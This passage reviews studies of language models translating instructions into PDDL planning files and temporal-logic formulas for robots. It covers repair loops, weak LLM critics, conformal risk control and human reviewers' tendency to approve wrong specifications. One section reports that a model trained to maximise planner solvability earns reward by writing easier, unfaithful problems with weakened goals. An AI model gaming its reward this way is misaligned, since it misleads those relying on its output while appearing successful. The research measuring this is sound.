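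Rosa and colleagues ran the loop on Planetarium problems and on 60 harder ones, in which actions take time or change quantities such as a rover's energy. They compared the final files with the references only after the loop had ended. In each cell of the table, the left figure is for a prompt without a worked example and the right figure is for one with an example.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
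|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium: passed all four checks | 50% / 58% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Planetarium: equivalent to the reference | 27% / 42% | 93% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Time and quantities: passed all four checks | 50% / 73% | 98% / 97% | 93% / 100% |
| Time and quantities: same structure as the reference | 0% / 7% | 7% / 13% | 25% / 22% |

On Planetarium, the two stronger models have almost closed the gap that GPT-4o showed in 2024. The loop contributed little, since 97% to 98% of Opus 4.7's first drafts and 93% to 97% of GPT-5.5's were already equivalent to the reference. However, the benchmark has been public since 2024, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

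Each run covered at most 60 Planetarium problems, too few to show much about rare failures. If Opus 4.7 got 5% of such problems wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of answering 60 in a row correctly. A perfect score therefore makes an error rate above 5% unlikely, but is compatible with one wrong task in every 25 or 30. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 problems without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the benchmark, and Rosa and colleagues note that much of their data is worded formally and stays close to the structure of the PDDL.

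### A different structure may still be right

The last row of the table measures something stricter than equivalence, so it is less alarming than it looks. The structural comparison allows for different names and a different order, but otherwise requires the same objects, starting facts, goal facts and quantity to minimise or maximise. It does not add implied facts to the goals before comparing them, so a file that leaves out "the arm is empty" would fail even where that fact follows from the others.

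The Planetarium problems show how much this matters, because each file can be compared with its reference both by structure and by equivalence. Without a worked example, Opus 4.7 matched the structure of 46 of the 60 references, but all 60 files were equivalent to their references, so the 14 mismatches were harmless. GPT-5.5 completed 59 problems with 11 mismatches, and 4 of the mismatched files stated a different task.

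A model can also learn the conventions of the reference files from a worked example. On a set of depot, logistics and satellite problems, one example raised GPT-5.5's rate of structural matches from 67% to 98%, which suggests that many of its earlier mismatches were stylistic. Opus 4.7 improved only from 61% to 67% on the same set.

No equivalence check exists for the problems with time and quantities, so the share of GPT-5.5's files that passed but were wrong could be anywhere from close to zero to about 90%. Some mismatches are errors, since Rosa and colleagues found files that left out the quantity to optimise or gave incomplete starting values. They suggest testing instead whether plans for the generated problem also work for the reference problem, so that differences in style would not count as mismatches.

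### How good the critic was

Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of the outputs by hand and compared their judgements with the critic's. The critic in these runs was GPT-4.1-mini.

| | Faithful to the request | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with them in 13 of 24 cases, little better than chance. Of the 12 files it accepted, 75% were faithful, compared with 71% of all 24, so its approval was almost no evidence that a file was faithful. The sample is small and the researchers chose it to cover different kinds of problems, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the critic errs in normal use.

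In one case, the request was for a rover to take a soil sample at a distant point and send the data to its lander while recharging as few times as possible. The file described the sampling task but omitted the instruction to minimise recharging, and the critic accepted it. A planner could then return a plan with unnecessary recharges, and VAL would approve it. In another case, the critic rejected a correct file on the mistaken grounds that a crate could not be both "clear" and on top of another crate. A crate is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, even if it sits on another crate.

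Wrongly rejecting a correct file can do more harm than a delay, because the repair loop then asks the model to change it. On the depot, logistics and satellite problems, 40 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 first drafts matched the reference structure, but only 34 did after repair.

Rosa and colleagues did not audit the critic in the runs with stronger models, but their results show that on Planetarium, without a worked example, the critic accepted all 59 of GPT-5.5's files, including the 4 that stated the wrong task.

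### Rewarding a model for solvable files

A developer can also use the planner to train the language model, by rewarding the model whenever the planner finds a solution. Nobody has to write correct PDDL files for this, but a model that writes the problem can earn the reward by making the problem easier. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on tasks from PlanBench. Their trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, wrote both the domain file and the problem file. They call the share of solvable outputs that are unfaithful "drift".

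| Method | Solvable | Solvable and faithful | Solvable but unfaithful | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, a planner solves | 35.5% | 28.3% | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o also repairs its files using the planner's messages | 54.3% | 43.0% | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| Training on solvability alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 35.7% |
| Training in three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

Repair helped GPT-4o solve more tasks correctly, but drift stayed about the same, so the joint risk rose from 7.2% to 11.3%. The planner's messages help a model produce a file that has a solution, whether or not the file states the right task. Training on solvability alone produced more solvable files than GPT-4o's plain translation but fewer faithful ones. The most common fault in the trained model's unfaithful files, at 38%, was a weakened goal, like the third goal in the blocks example.

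In the last method, one model learns to write the files, predict whether the planner will succeed, and repair failures. Without the predictions, drift rose to 33.3%. The reason they make the files more faithful is not obvious, because the model learns them from the planner's results and never sees a correct file. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictions track correctness if solvability and correctness rarely disagree on the model's own outputs. Drift is exactly this kind of disagreement, so the low figure is an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee elsewhere.

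### Generating the domain file

A wrong action in the domain file affects every problem that uses it. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, had language models write domain files from descriptions of the actions. They scored each result against a correct domain by exchanging plans in both directions:

```
score = half of (share of the correct domain's plans that work in the generated one
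                 + share of the generated domain's plans that work in the correct one)
```

The delivery truck from the previous section shows why both directions are necessary. Suppose the generated domain omits the rule that the truck must be in Paris to load the package there. The only correct three-step plan, "load, drive, unload", still works, so the first share is 100%. But a planner using the generated domain would also find "drive, load, unload", which fails in the correct domain. Only one of the two plans works there, so the second share is 50% and the score is 75%. A low first share is a sign that the generated domain is too strict, and a low second share is a sign that it permits too much.

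Oswald and colleagues also gave the models feedback during generation. One kind reported any known correct plan that failed in the generated domain. The other reported any missing landmark, which is a set of actions at least one of which must appear in every correct plan. Neither would reveal the truck error, because the correct plan still works and the impossible plan contains the same three actions.

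The feedback helped overall, raising GPT-5-mini's average score over eight domains from 54% to between 64% and 72%, depending on the method. Perfect scores rose from 17 of 160 runs to between 27 and 35. With both kinds of feedback and a search for the most useful messages, GPT-5-mini produced a perfect version of each of the eight domains at least once. A user without the correct domain would not know which runs were perfect.

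Results look better when measured by how often planners find a plan. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks each action, assembles the domain and revises it until at least one planner can solve a practice problem. They then tried ten new problems in each of ten domains. Planners found a plan for 95% of them when DeepSeek-v4-flash had written the domain and for 93% with GPT-5-mini. In Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects, the rates were only 47% and 33% respectively.

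A missing precondition usually makes a problem easier to solve, and these rates do not show that the plans would work in the correct domain. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini on Miconic, an elevator domain. Planners solved every Miconic problem with the domains from Liu and colleagues' system, but the average Miconic score with feedback in Oswald and colleagues' study was between 70% and 93%. The studies used different descriptions and methods, so the difference is only suggestive.

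Liu and colleagues also measured what share of the correct preconditions and effects appeared in the generated domains, and found 97% to 99%. That is good evidence that little was missing. But the measure excludes wrong facts that the model added, and a single missing precondition can permit an impossible plan.

### Repairing a faulty domain file

Testing a domain with plans that should fail can show that it permits too much. An engineer would reveal the truck error immediately by supplying "drive, load, unload" as a plan that must fail at its second step. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) used such plans, together with plans that must succeed, on 12 domains. Other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects in these domains.

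An existing symbolic method finds the smallest set of changes that gives the expected result on every test. If several sets are equally small, it picks one arbitrarily because it doesn't use the meaning of names such as "load". A language model can use these names to infer what an action should require. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 and the symbolic method scored 0.49, where 1 means that the proposed changes exactly match the true corrections.

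But GLM 5.2 had not seen the tests, and its repaired domains passed only 82% of them on average, and only 6% in a domain called Thoughtful. Seeing the tests raised the models' best average to 92% (DeepSeek V4 Pro), but the result for Thoughtful was still 6%. The symbolic method's repairs pass every test by construction. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore propose having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a symbolic program ensure that the chosen ones pass, but they have not yet built such a system.

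## Robot instructions translated into temporal logic

A PDDL goal normally describes only the state in which a plan should end. Many instructions to robots also concern what happens on the way, such as the order of two errands or a room to avoid. Temporal logic can express this, and some planners accept a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of a PDDL goal. A language model can write the formula, and the planner then looks for a plan whose execution satisfies it.

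### A red box and two formulas

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use the instruction "pick up the red box and place it in storage". The robot's software can tell when the robot picks up the red box, when it is in the storage area, and when it puts something down. The correct formula nests one "eventually" inside another, and a wrong one puts them side by side:

```
Nested:  eventually(picks_red_box and eventually(in_storage and puts_down))
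Flat:    eventually(picks_red_box) and eventually(in_storage and puts_down)
```

In the nested formula, the inner "eventually" applies from the moment the robot picks up the box, so the putting down cannot come earlier. In the flat formula, both operators apply from the start, so either event may come first. Suppose there is also a bottle, which the robot is already carrying in the second run below.

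| What the robot does | Nested | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the red box, drives to storage, puts the box down | true | true |
| Drives to storage, puts the bottle down, drives back, picks up the red box | false | true |
| Picks up the red box, puts it down in the corridor, fetches the bottle, puts the bottle down in storage | true | true |

The second run ends with the red box still in the robot's gripper, and this run satisfies only the flat formula. The flat formula is well-formed and uses the right names, so it would pass both a parser and a name lookup.

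The third run shows that even the nested formula is not quite faithful, because "puts_down" doesn't specify which object. A planner that avoids unnecessary steps would be unlikely to choose this run. But the nested formula counts as correct in the dataset, so a translation can be marked right and still allow this run.

An instruction to visit places in order can mean several things. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) distinguishes between visiting places in any order, a "sequenced visit" and an "ordered visit". A sequenced visit, which is what nesting gives, lets the robot go to the later place first, as long as it returns there after visiting the earlier one. An ordered visit forbids this. Few people would mind if a robot told to "go to the kitchen, then the office" passed through the office on its way to the kitchen, but they would mind if a robot told to "clean your wheels,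 then enter the ward" entered the ward before cleaning its wheels.

Most of the mistakes Sundarsingh and colleagues saw were misplaced parentheses. GPT-4o translated an instruction to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there as "eventually(monument and photo) and always(monument)". The "always(monument)" part should have been inside the first pair of parentheses. As written, the formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first moment, so no plan can satisfy it unless the robot starts there.

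Newer models make fewer mistakes. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra once each on 678 instructions from the ConformalNL2LTL dataset. Opus translated 91.0% correctly and Astra, at a low reasoning setting, 88.5%. Typos and inconsistent names in the data may have caused some of the failures. On more deeply nested formulas about five colours, Opus and Astra got 74.0% and 73.3% right, respectively. On 599 commands for a mine rover that sometimes places explosives, they got 97.2% and 96.2% right, so even Opus produced about 17 wrong formulas.

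Schön and colleagues also built a translator in which a small model answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid, instead of generating text. A program then assembles the formula from the answers, which guarantees that it is well-formed. For 99.4% of the 678 instructions, some set of answers would have produced the correct formula, but the translator produced it for only 80.0%. Nearly all its errors were therefore well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, produced when the correct formula was available.

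### Conformal prediction

If one formula in ten is wrong with no sign of the error, a robot needs a way to decide when to act and when to ask for help. Models are often confident and wrong, so the model's confidence alone is not enough. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any measure of confidence, even a poor one, into a guarantee about how often errors occur. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a practical account.

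Suppose a model has to choose the next symbol of a formula and gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1. The method needs calibration examples, which are questions the model has not seen in training and whose right answers somebody has already determined. Take 19 of them and an allowed error rate of 10%:

1. For each example, compute a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
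2. Sort the 19 scores and take the 18th lowest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* examples and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7.
3. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every candidate with a confidence of at least 0.3. These candidates form the prediction set.

The set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. That score has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right answer.

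The guarantee requires the 20 questions to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If the confidences were random numbers, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be too large to be useful.

If the set contains only one candidate, the system can put it straight into the formula. A larger set indicates uncertainty, and the system can ask for help.

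### ConformalNL2LTL

Sundarsingh and colleagues apply this method to a formula that two language models build one symbol at a time. The main model, GPT-4o, receives the robot's skills, rules for naming things, some examples, the instruction, and the formula so far. It then gives ten separate answers for the next symbol.

The system discards answers that break the rules and counts the rest. In the paper's example, which uses five answers for brevity, the formula so far is "eventually(". Two answers are "pick up the red box", one is "pick up the red package", one is "pick up the green bottle", and one is gibberish. The system discards the gibberish and treats "box" and "package" as the same object because the words are close in meaning. That leaves 75% for the box and 25% for the bottle, and the system uses these shares as the confidences. Merging the two names would be a mistake if the room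 contained both a red box and a red package. The system prevents this only for numbered objects, such as box 1 and package 2.

Whole instructions are exchangeable if they come from the same source, but the symbols within a formula are not, because each depends on the ones before it. Each calibration instruction therefore gets a single score, which is 1 minus the lowest share that either of the two models gave to the right symbol at any step. With 200 calibration instructions and a target of 99%, the cut-off is the second-highest score.

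For a new instruction, the system repeats these steps until the formula is complete:

1. It keeps every candidate symbol whose share from GPT-4o passes the cut-off. If there is only one, that symbol goes into the formula.
2. If there are several, a second model, DeepSeek v3, answers the same question, and the system keeps only the candidates that pass for both models.
3. If several still remain, the user chooses one.
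4. If none remains, or the user sees that the right one is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

The table gives the results with and without the second model.

| Target | Correct formulas | Steps needing the user | Formulas needing the user | Correct, without second model | Formulas needing the user, without second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
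| 97% | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% | 97% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The main result is 99.24% success with user intervention in 0.378% of steps. The more informative figure for a user is the 4% of instructions that led to a question. The second model mainly saves the user work, since without it the user had to help with more than a third of the formulas at the same target.

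It also seems to correct some of GPT-4o's errors. When GPT-4o used its most frequent answer at every step, it got 87.4% of 182 instructions right. At the 95% target, the full system got 94.44% right without asking the user anything.

These figures hold under fairly narrow conditions, since all the instructions came from 1,000 delivery and transport tasks the researchers had prepared. They drew 200 for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated this ten times, so each row is based on about 200 tests. A system with a true error rate of 2% would make two errors or fewer in 200 tests about a quarter of the time. The percentages are slightly puzzling, because ten rounds of 20 tests can only average to a multiple of 0.5%. The averages may leave out translations that stopped without producing a formula, and counting those as failures would lower the success rates.

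The proof also assumes a "benign user", who picks the right symbol whenever the system offers it. To do that, the user has to read an unfinished formula and judge whether "and" or "until" comes next. In the most dangerous case, nearly all of GPT-4o's answers are the same wrong symbol, so the set contains only that symbol and the system uses it without asking the user.

### Translating the formula back

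ConformalNL2LTL has to control how the formula is written, but *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) works with any translator because it uses only the instruction and the finished formula. It either accepts the formula or abstains, withholding the formula so that the robot does nothing. It bases this decision on two warning signs.

One score comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into an English sentence without seeing the original instruction. GPT-5.4 then compares this sentence with the original and gives marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average mark, with the mark expressed as a fraction of 100.

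One of the paper's examples is an instruction that if one condition holds, another must too, and that this must always be the case "for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator applied the whole rule only between times 3 and 12. The reference formula applies it at all times and requires the second condition to hold from 3 to 12 units after the first. The judge's ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68 gave a score of 0.318, and the system withheld the translator's formula. That decision was correct by the benchmark, but many people would read the instruction as the translator did. In the same benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas.

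Translating a formula back into English can also hide the error it is supposed to reveal. The flat formula for the red box might be translated back as "at some point the robot picks up the red box, and at some point it puts something down in storage". A judge who reads "and" as "and then" would see little wrong with it. GPT-5.2 also wrote the formulas in the LTL and STL tests, so if it misunderstood an operator, it could repeat the mistake when translating back and produce English that matches the original instruction.

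Schön and colleagues check training data with a round trip in the other direction. Claude Opus 5.5 rewords a sentence whose formula they already know, and a separate call to the model translates the new wording into a formula. A program can then decide exactly whether the two formulas are equivalent, so no judge is needed. Of 7,780 rewordings, 7,488 passed. This check requires having the right formula in advance, which a robot's user does not.

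### Translating again

The other sign is disagreement between repeated translations. The translator processes the same instruction five times with some randomness, and the system groups equivalent formulas. If the largest group contains three of the five formulas, the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Amazon also uses redundant translation in a commercial product.

Five attempts at a translation can agree and still be wrong, because a model that consistently misreads a phrase will produce the same wrong formula every time. For STL, 37.5% of the translations were wrong when all five attempts agreed, compared with 77.8% when they disagreed.

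*SCP-NL2TL* averages the two scores. Wang and colleagues test this average by computing how often a randomly chosen wrong translation scores worse than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The averaged score reached 71% for STL and 92% for SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlaps". In both logics, it did better than either score alone.

So the judge is far from reliable, as was the critic in Rosa and colleagues' repair loop for PDDL. But nobody had measured that critic's reliability before using it, whereas this system sets its threshold on examples with known answers. A poor judge therefore makes the system accept fewer formulas but doesn't raise the permitted risk.

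### How many errors the threshold allows

*SCP-NL2TL* limits the joint risk, which is the share of all inputs that lead to an accepted but wrong formula. Wrong formulas that the system withholds don't count, so a system that always abstains has a joint risk of zero. The joint risk therefore means little without the acceptance rate.

The threshold comes from conformal risk control. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from the question of whether a set contains the right answer to the average of other kinds of loss. In this case, the loss is 1 for an accepted error and 0 for anything else. The system chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

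```
(wrong calibration translations accepted + 1) / (calibration examples + 1)  ≤  risk budget
```

With 199 calibration examples and a budget of 5%, the left side is (k + 1)/200, so *k* can be at most 9. The system goes through the calibration examples from the lowest score up, counts the wrong ones, and sets the threshold just before the tenth.

The extra 1 stands for the new input, which might also be an accepted error. Whatever the scores, at most ten of the 200 inputs (the 199 examples and the new one) can be errors that a threshold set from the other 199 would accept. Under exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the probability that it is an accepted error is at most 10/200, or 5%.

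The number of formulas the system can accept within this budget depends on the score. Suppose the translator receives 1,000 instructions and gets 30% of them wrong.

| | Perfect score | Useless score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulas accepted | 700 | 117 |
| Wrong formulas accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Formulas withheld | 250 | 833 |
| Share of accepted formulas that are wrong | 6.7% | 30% |

A perfect score ranks every correct formula above every wrong one. A system using it accepts all the correct formulas, then wrong ones until it reaches the 5% limit on joint risk. It accepts 75% of inputs in total, the most that any score allows within that limit. With a useless score, the system accepts a random sixth of the formulas, which are wrong as often as the rest. Its joint risk is also exactly 5%, but users should trust the formulas it accepts no more than if there had been no selection.

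Sometimes no threshold keeps the risk within the chosen limit. With five attempts per instruction, the agreement score can take only five values, so many translations tie for the best score. On 600 STL calibration examples, 161 of these tied translations were wrong. A threshold must accept all the tied translations or none, so the smallest risk the rule could certify was 162/601, or 27%. With a limit of 10%, the system abstained on everything. Back-translation gives finer scores, and averaging them with the agreement scores lowered the minimum to 4.8%.

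### Acceptance rates and observed risks

With all difficulty levels combined and a budget of 10%, *SCP-NL2TL* accepted 34.7% of the STL translations, 88.9% of the SpaTiaL translations and none of the LTL translations. These rates differ largely because the translators differed in accuracy. GPT-5.2, given twenty examples, was wrong on about 48% of the STL instructions, while a small model trained for SpaTiaL was wrong on about 15% of the SpaTiaL instructions.

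For STL, 34.7% of formulas were accepted. A perfect score would have allowed 62% and a useless one 21%, so the actual score was closer to useless. If the accepted formulas used up the whole 10% error budget, 29% of them were wrong (0.10 divided by 0.347).

Wang and colleagues also calibrated each difficulty level separately, with 200 examples for calibration and 150 for testing. The table gives the average joint risk over 100 random splits of the data. For LTL and STL, difficulty is the number of basic statements in the reference formula.

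| | Wrong without selection | Joint risk, 5% budget | Joint risk, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL, up to two statements | 42.3% | abstains on everything | 6.9% |
| STL, three | 43.4% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| STL, four or more | 55.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| LTL, up to two statements | 64.9% | abstains on everything | abstains on everything |
| LTL, three | 50.3% | abstains on everything | 7.7% |
| LTL, four or more | 50.3% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
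| SpaTiaL, simple | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| SpaTiaL, medium | 14.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| SpaTiaL, complex | 30.9% | 4.6% | 8.8% |

Every average is within its budget. For comparison, Wang and colleagues set the threshold by the ordinary conformal rule, which is designed to include the right answers and does not count accepted errors. With a 5% budget on the shortest LTL instructions, that threshold accepted about 91 wrong formulas out of 150.

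The shortest LTL instructions were the hardest, because nearly all their difficulty lies in combining a few operators correctly. Of the errors at this level, 53% were confused operators and 42% were wrong nesting, as in the flat formula for the red box. The two scores also detect these errors least well.

The budget matters only if it is smaller than the translator's error rate. On Schön and colleagues' version of the delivery tasks, Opus 5.5 was wrong 9% of the time, so a system with a 10% budget could accept everything it wrote. To be useful with such a translator, *SCP-NL2TL* would need a much smaller budget, which requires more calibration examples.

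After an abstention, the user still has a task to do, so the natural response is to reword the instruction and try again. If users did this until the system stopped abstaining, and the attempts were independent, the share of tasks ending in a wrong formula would rise from 10% to the 29% calculated above for STL.

### Unfamiliar instructions

Both guarantees require future instructions to resemble the calibration data. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by calibrating their system on delivery tasks and then giving it instructions about sending messages, talking to people and exploring. Only 84.5% of the formulas were correct with a target of 99%, and 79.5% with a target of 95%.

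At the 99% target, the system's error rate was about 20 times as high on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones (15.5% compared with 0.76%), but the share of formulas for which it asked the user rose only from 4% to 6%. Most of the errors occurred because the right symbol was missing from one or both models' sets.

*SCP-NL2TL* tries to detect unfamiliar instructions before translating them. It represents each instruction as a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and measures its distance to the nearest instructions in a reference collection. It then compares this distance with the distances for 50 other familiar instructions, and rejects the new instruction if at most one of the 50 is as far away or farther. This rule rejects at most 5% of familiar instructions on average, but it isn't guaranteed to catch unfamiliar ones.

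Wang and colleagues tested this on STL by calibrating at one difficulty level and testing at another, with a 10% budget. When they calibrated on formulas with three statements and tested on longer ones, the screen lowered the joint risk from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they calibrated on the longest formulas and tested on those with three statements, the risk was 15.1% with or without the screen, because the instructions with three statements did not look unusual next to the longer ones.

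The guarantee also fails if the translator changes, even if the instructions stay the same. If a company updates the model behind its service, the old calibration examples no longer describe the translator in use. The screen cannot detect the update because it checks only the instruction.

### An average in which every error counts the same

The 5% in the worked example is an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that such an average is taken over both the calibration data and the new input. A developer, however, has only one set of calibration data, which may by chance make the translator look better than it is. With 199 examples and a budget of 5%, up to about one calibration set in ten would give a threshold with a true risk above 7%. The developer can't tell from the set itself whether it is one of these. More examples reduce the variation, and Angelopoulos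 and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes.

A method can meet its target on average and still fail on every input from one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Prediction sets that are always right for group A and never right for group B would meet a 90% target. A robot could likewise meet a 5% risk budget by translating all simple errands correctly and accepting a wrong formula for every instruction that contains "unless", if those instructions made up 5% of the total. Developers can calibrate such groups separately, as Wang and colleagues did with difficulty levels, but they have to identify the groups in advance and collect enough examples of each. Nobody can guarantee the target for every individual input without further assumptions.

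Both systems count every wrong formula as one error, whether it makes the robot take an unnecessary photo or drops the rule never to enter a certain room. Errors could instead be weighted by their harm, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their result for any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose a lost safety rule had a weight of 1 and an unnecessary photo a weight of 0.1. With 199 calibration examples and a 5% budget, the accepted errors could have a total weight of 9, which equals nine lost safety rules or 90 unnecessary photos. But a person would have to judge the harm of every wrong formula in the calibration data, and nine accepted formulas without their safety rule may still be far too many.

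This kind of evidence is impractical for certifying very small risks. With n calibration examples, the smallest risk the system can certify is 1/(n + 1), even if it accepts no wrong example. A risk limit of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 examples. Aviation aims for less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Certifying a risk of one in a billion per instruction would require about a billion labelled examples, which would take 1,900 years to label at one a minute without a break.

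However, the bound concerns wrong formulas, and most wrong formulas do not cause an accident. Rules that don't depend on the translation can guard against some of the remaining danger. For example, NL2RCtrl itself adds the rule "never enter an obstacle" to every formula.

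## Whether people notice a wrong specification when they read it

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on a person. ConformalNL2LTL relies on a user to pick the right symbol, and safety standards rely on experts to read the requirements and notice errors. Researchers often recommend formal specifications on the grounds that people can read them, but few have tested this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system easier for people to interpret. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

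### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes model checking and synthesis. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw the map of a simple game on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. A specification in signal temporal logic restricted the routes that blue could take. The participant chose one of three answers:

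- The specification is valid, because every route that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no route satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some route satisfies it and still loses.

Someone who approves a real robot's specification has to answer much the same question, because the robot may take any route the formula permits.

Participants judged 30 cases each, drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned money for correct answers. Each case showed the formula raw, as indented English text, or as a decision tree. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

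Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time without reading them would have scored about 50%.

People who knew more about formal methods did better, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Education was also a significant factor in the main analysis, but its separate correlation with the score was not significant. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and those familiar with formal methods were highly confident in both cases.

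### The tendency to approve

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they were usually wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. Finding a winning route does not show that a specification is valid, because a single losing route makes it invalid.

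The same thing could happen with "pump implies closed", the valve formula without "always". It is true on every ordinary run, so a reader who imagines only those runs may approve it. To find the error, the reader has to look for a run that satisfies the formula but is still unacceptable.

A habit of approving specifications causes harm only when a specification is wrong, which is also the only case in which a review can prevent damage. Suppose that 10 out of 100 formulas are wrong, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The reviewer judges 84 of the 100 formulas correctly but approves 7 of the 10 wrong ones. About 8% of the 88 approved formulas are wrong, compared with 10% of all formulas before the review.

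Favourable ratings from readers are weak evidence that a specification is correct. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated specifications written by a language model about as highly as the reference ones. These ratings show that the specifications made a good impression, but not that the students would have noticed an error.

### Misreading "until"

Even a careful reader can approve the wrong formula by misunderstanding an operator. Greenman and colleagues, whose results on writing LTL appeared at the start, also asked people to read it. Over two years they tested 29 researchers and 158 students from three runs of a university logic course. Reading was easier than writing. In the later rounds, students described 23% to 24% of the formulas wrongly in English, and researchers described 15% wrongly.

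A common misreading concerned "until". The formula "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Half of the students in one round and 9 of 11 in another treated it as if y might never happen, as did two of the researchers. A less common misreading was that x has to stop at the moment when y happens. Suppose the formula is "alarm until reset":

| What happens | Correct reading | Read as "a reset may never come" | Read as "the alarm must be off at the reset" |
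|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds for ever and nobody resets it | false | true | false |
| The alarm is still on in the state in which somebody resets it | true | true | false |
| The alarm sounds, and is off in the state in which somebody resets it | true | true | true |

An engineer who wants the alarm to keep sounding for as long as nobody resets it could easily approve this formula without noticing that it also requires somebody to reset the alarm. A model checker would report a fault in an alarm that correctly kept sounding in an empty building, and a synthesis tool would find the task unrealizable because a controller cannot make a person press the reset button.

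Experts make such errors too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on temporal logic. The participants got about 20% of the descriptions and 34% of the formulas wrong, although some were short of time and many questions concerned a variant of LTL for runs that end. For "red is on exactly once", several wrote "eventually(red and next(always(not red)))". A light that flashes red twice and then stays off satisfies this formula, because red is on at the second flash and never comes on again. A reviewer with the same misconception would approve this formula from a language model.

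### Making reviewers draw examples

If people approve specifications too quickly, one remedy is to make them produce evidence first. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults and a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. This time the only answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

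A control group judged whether each of ten specifications was valid. Two other groups had to draw routes before they could answer. They needed three routes that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

The control group got 62% right, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. With only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

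The routes people drew may explain why drawing them helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the routes did not satisfy the specification. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found three permitted routes that won, as the rules required, but overlooked the permitted routes that lost. Examples that reviewers choose themselves can therefore support a mistaken approval. One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

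Accuracy in this experiment did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the approval bias may depend on how researchers pose the question.

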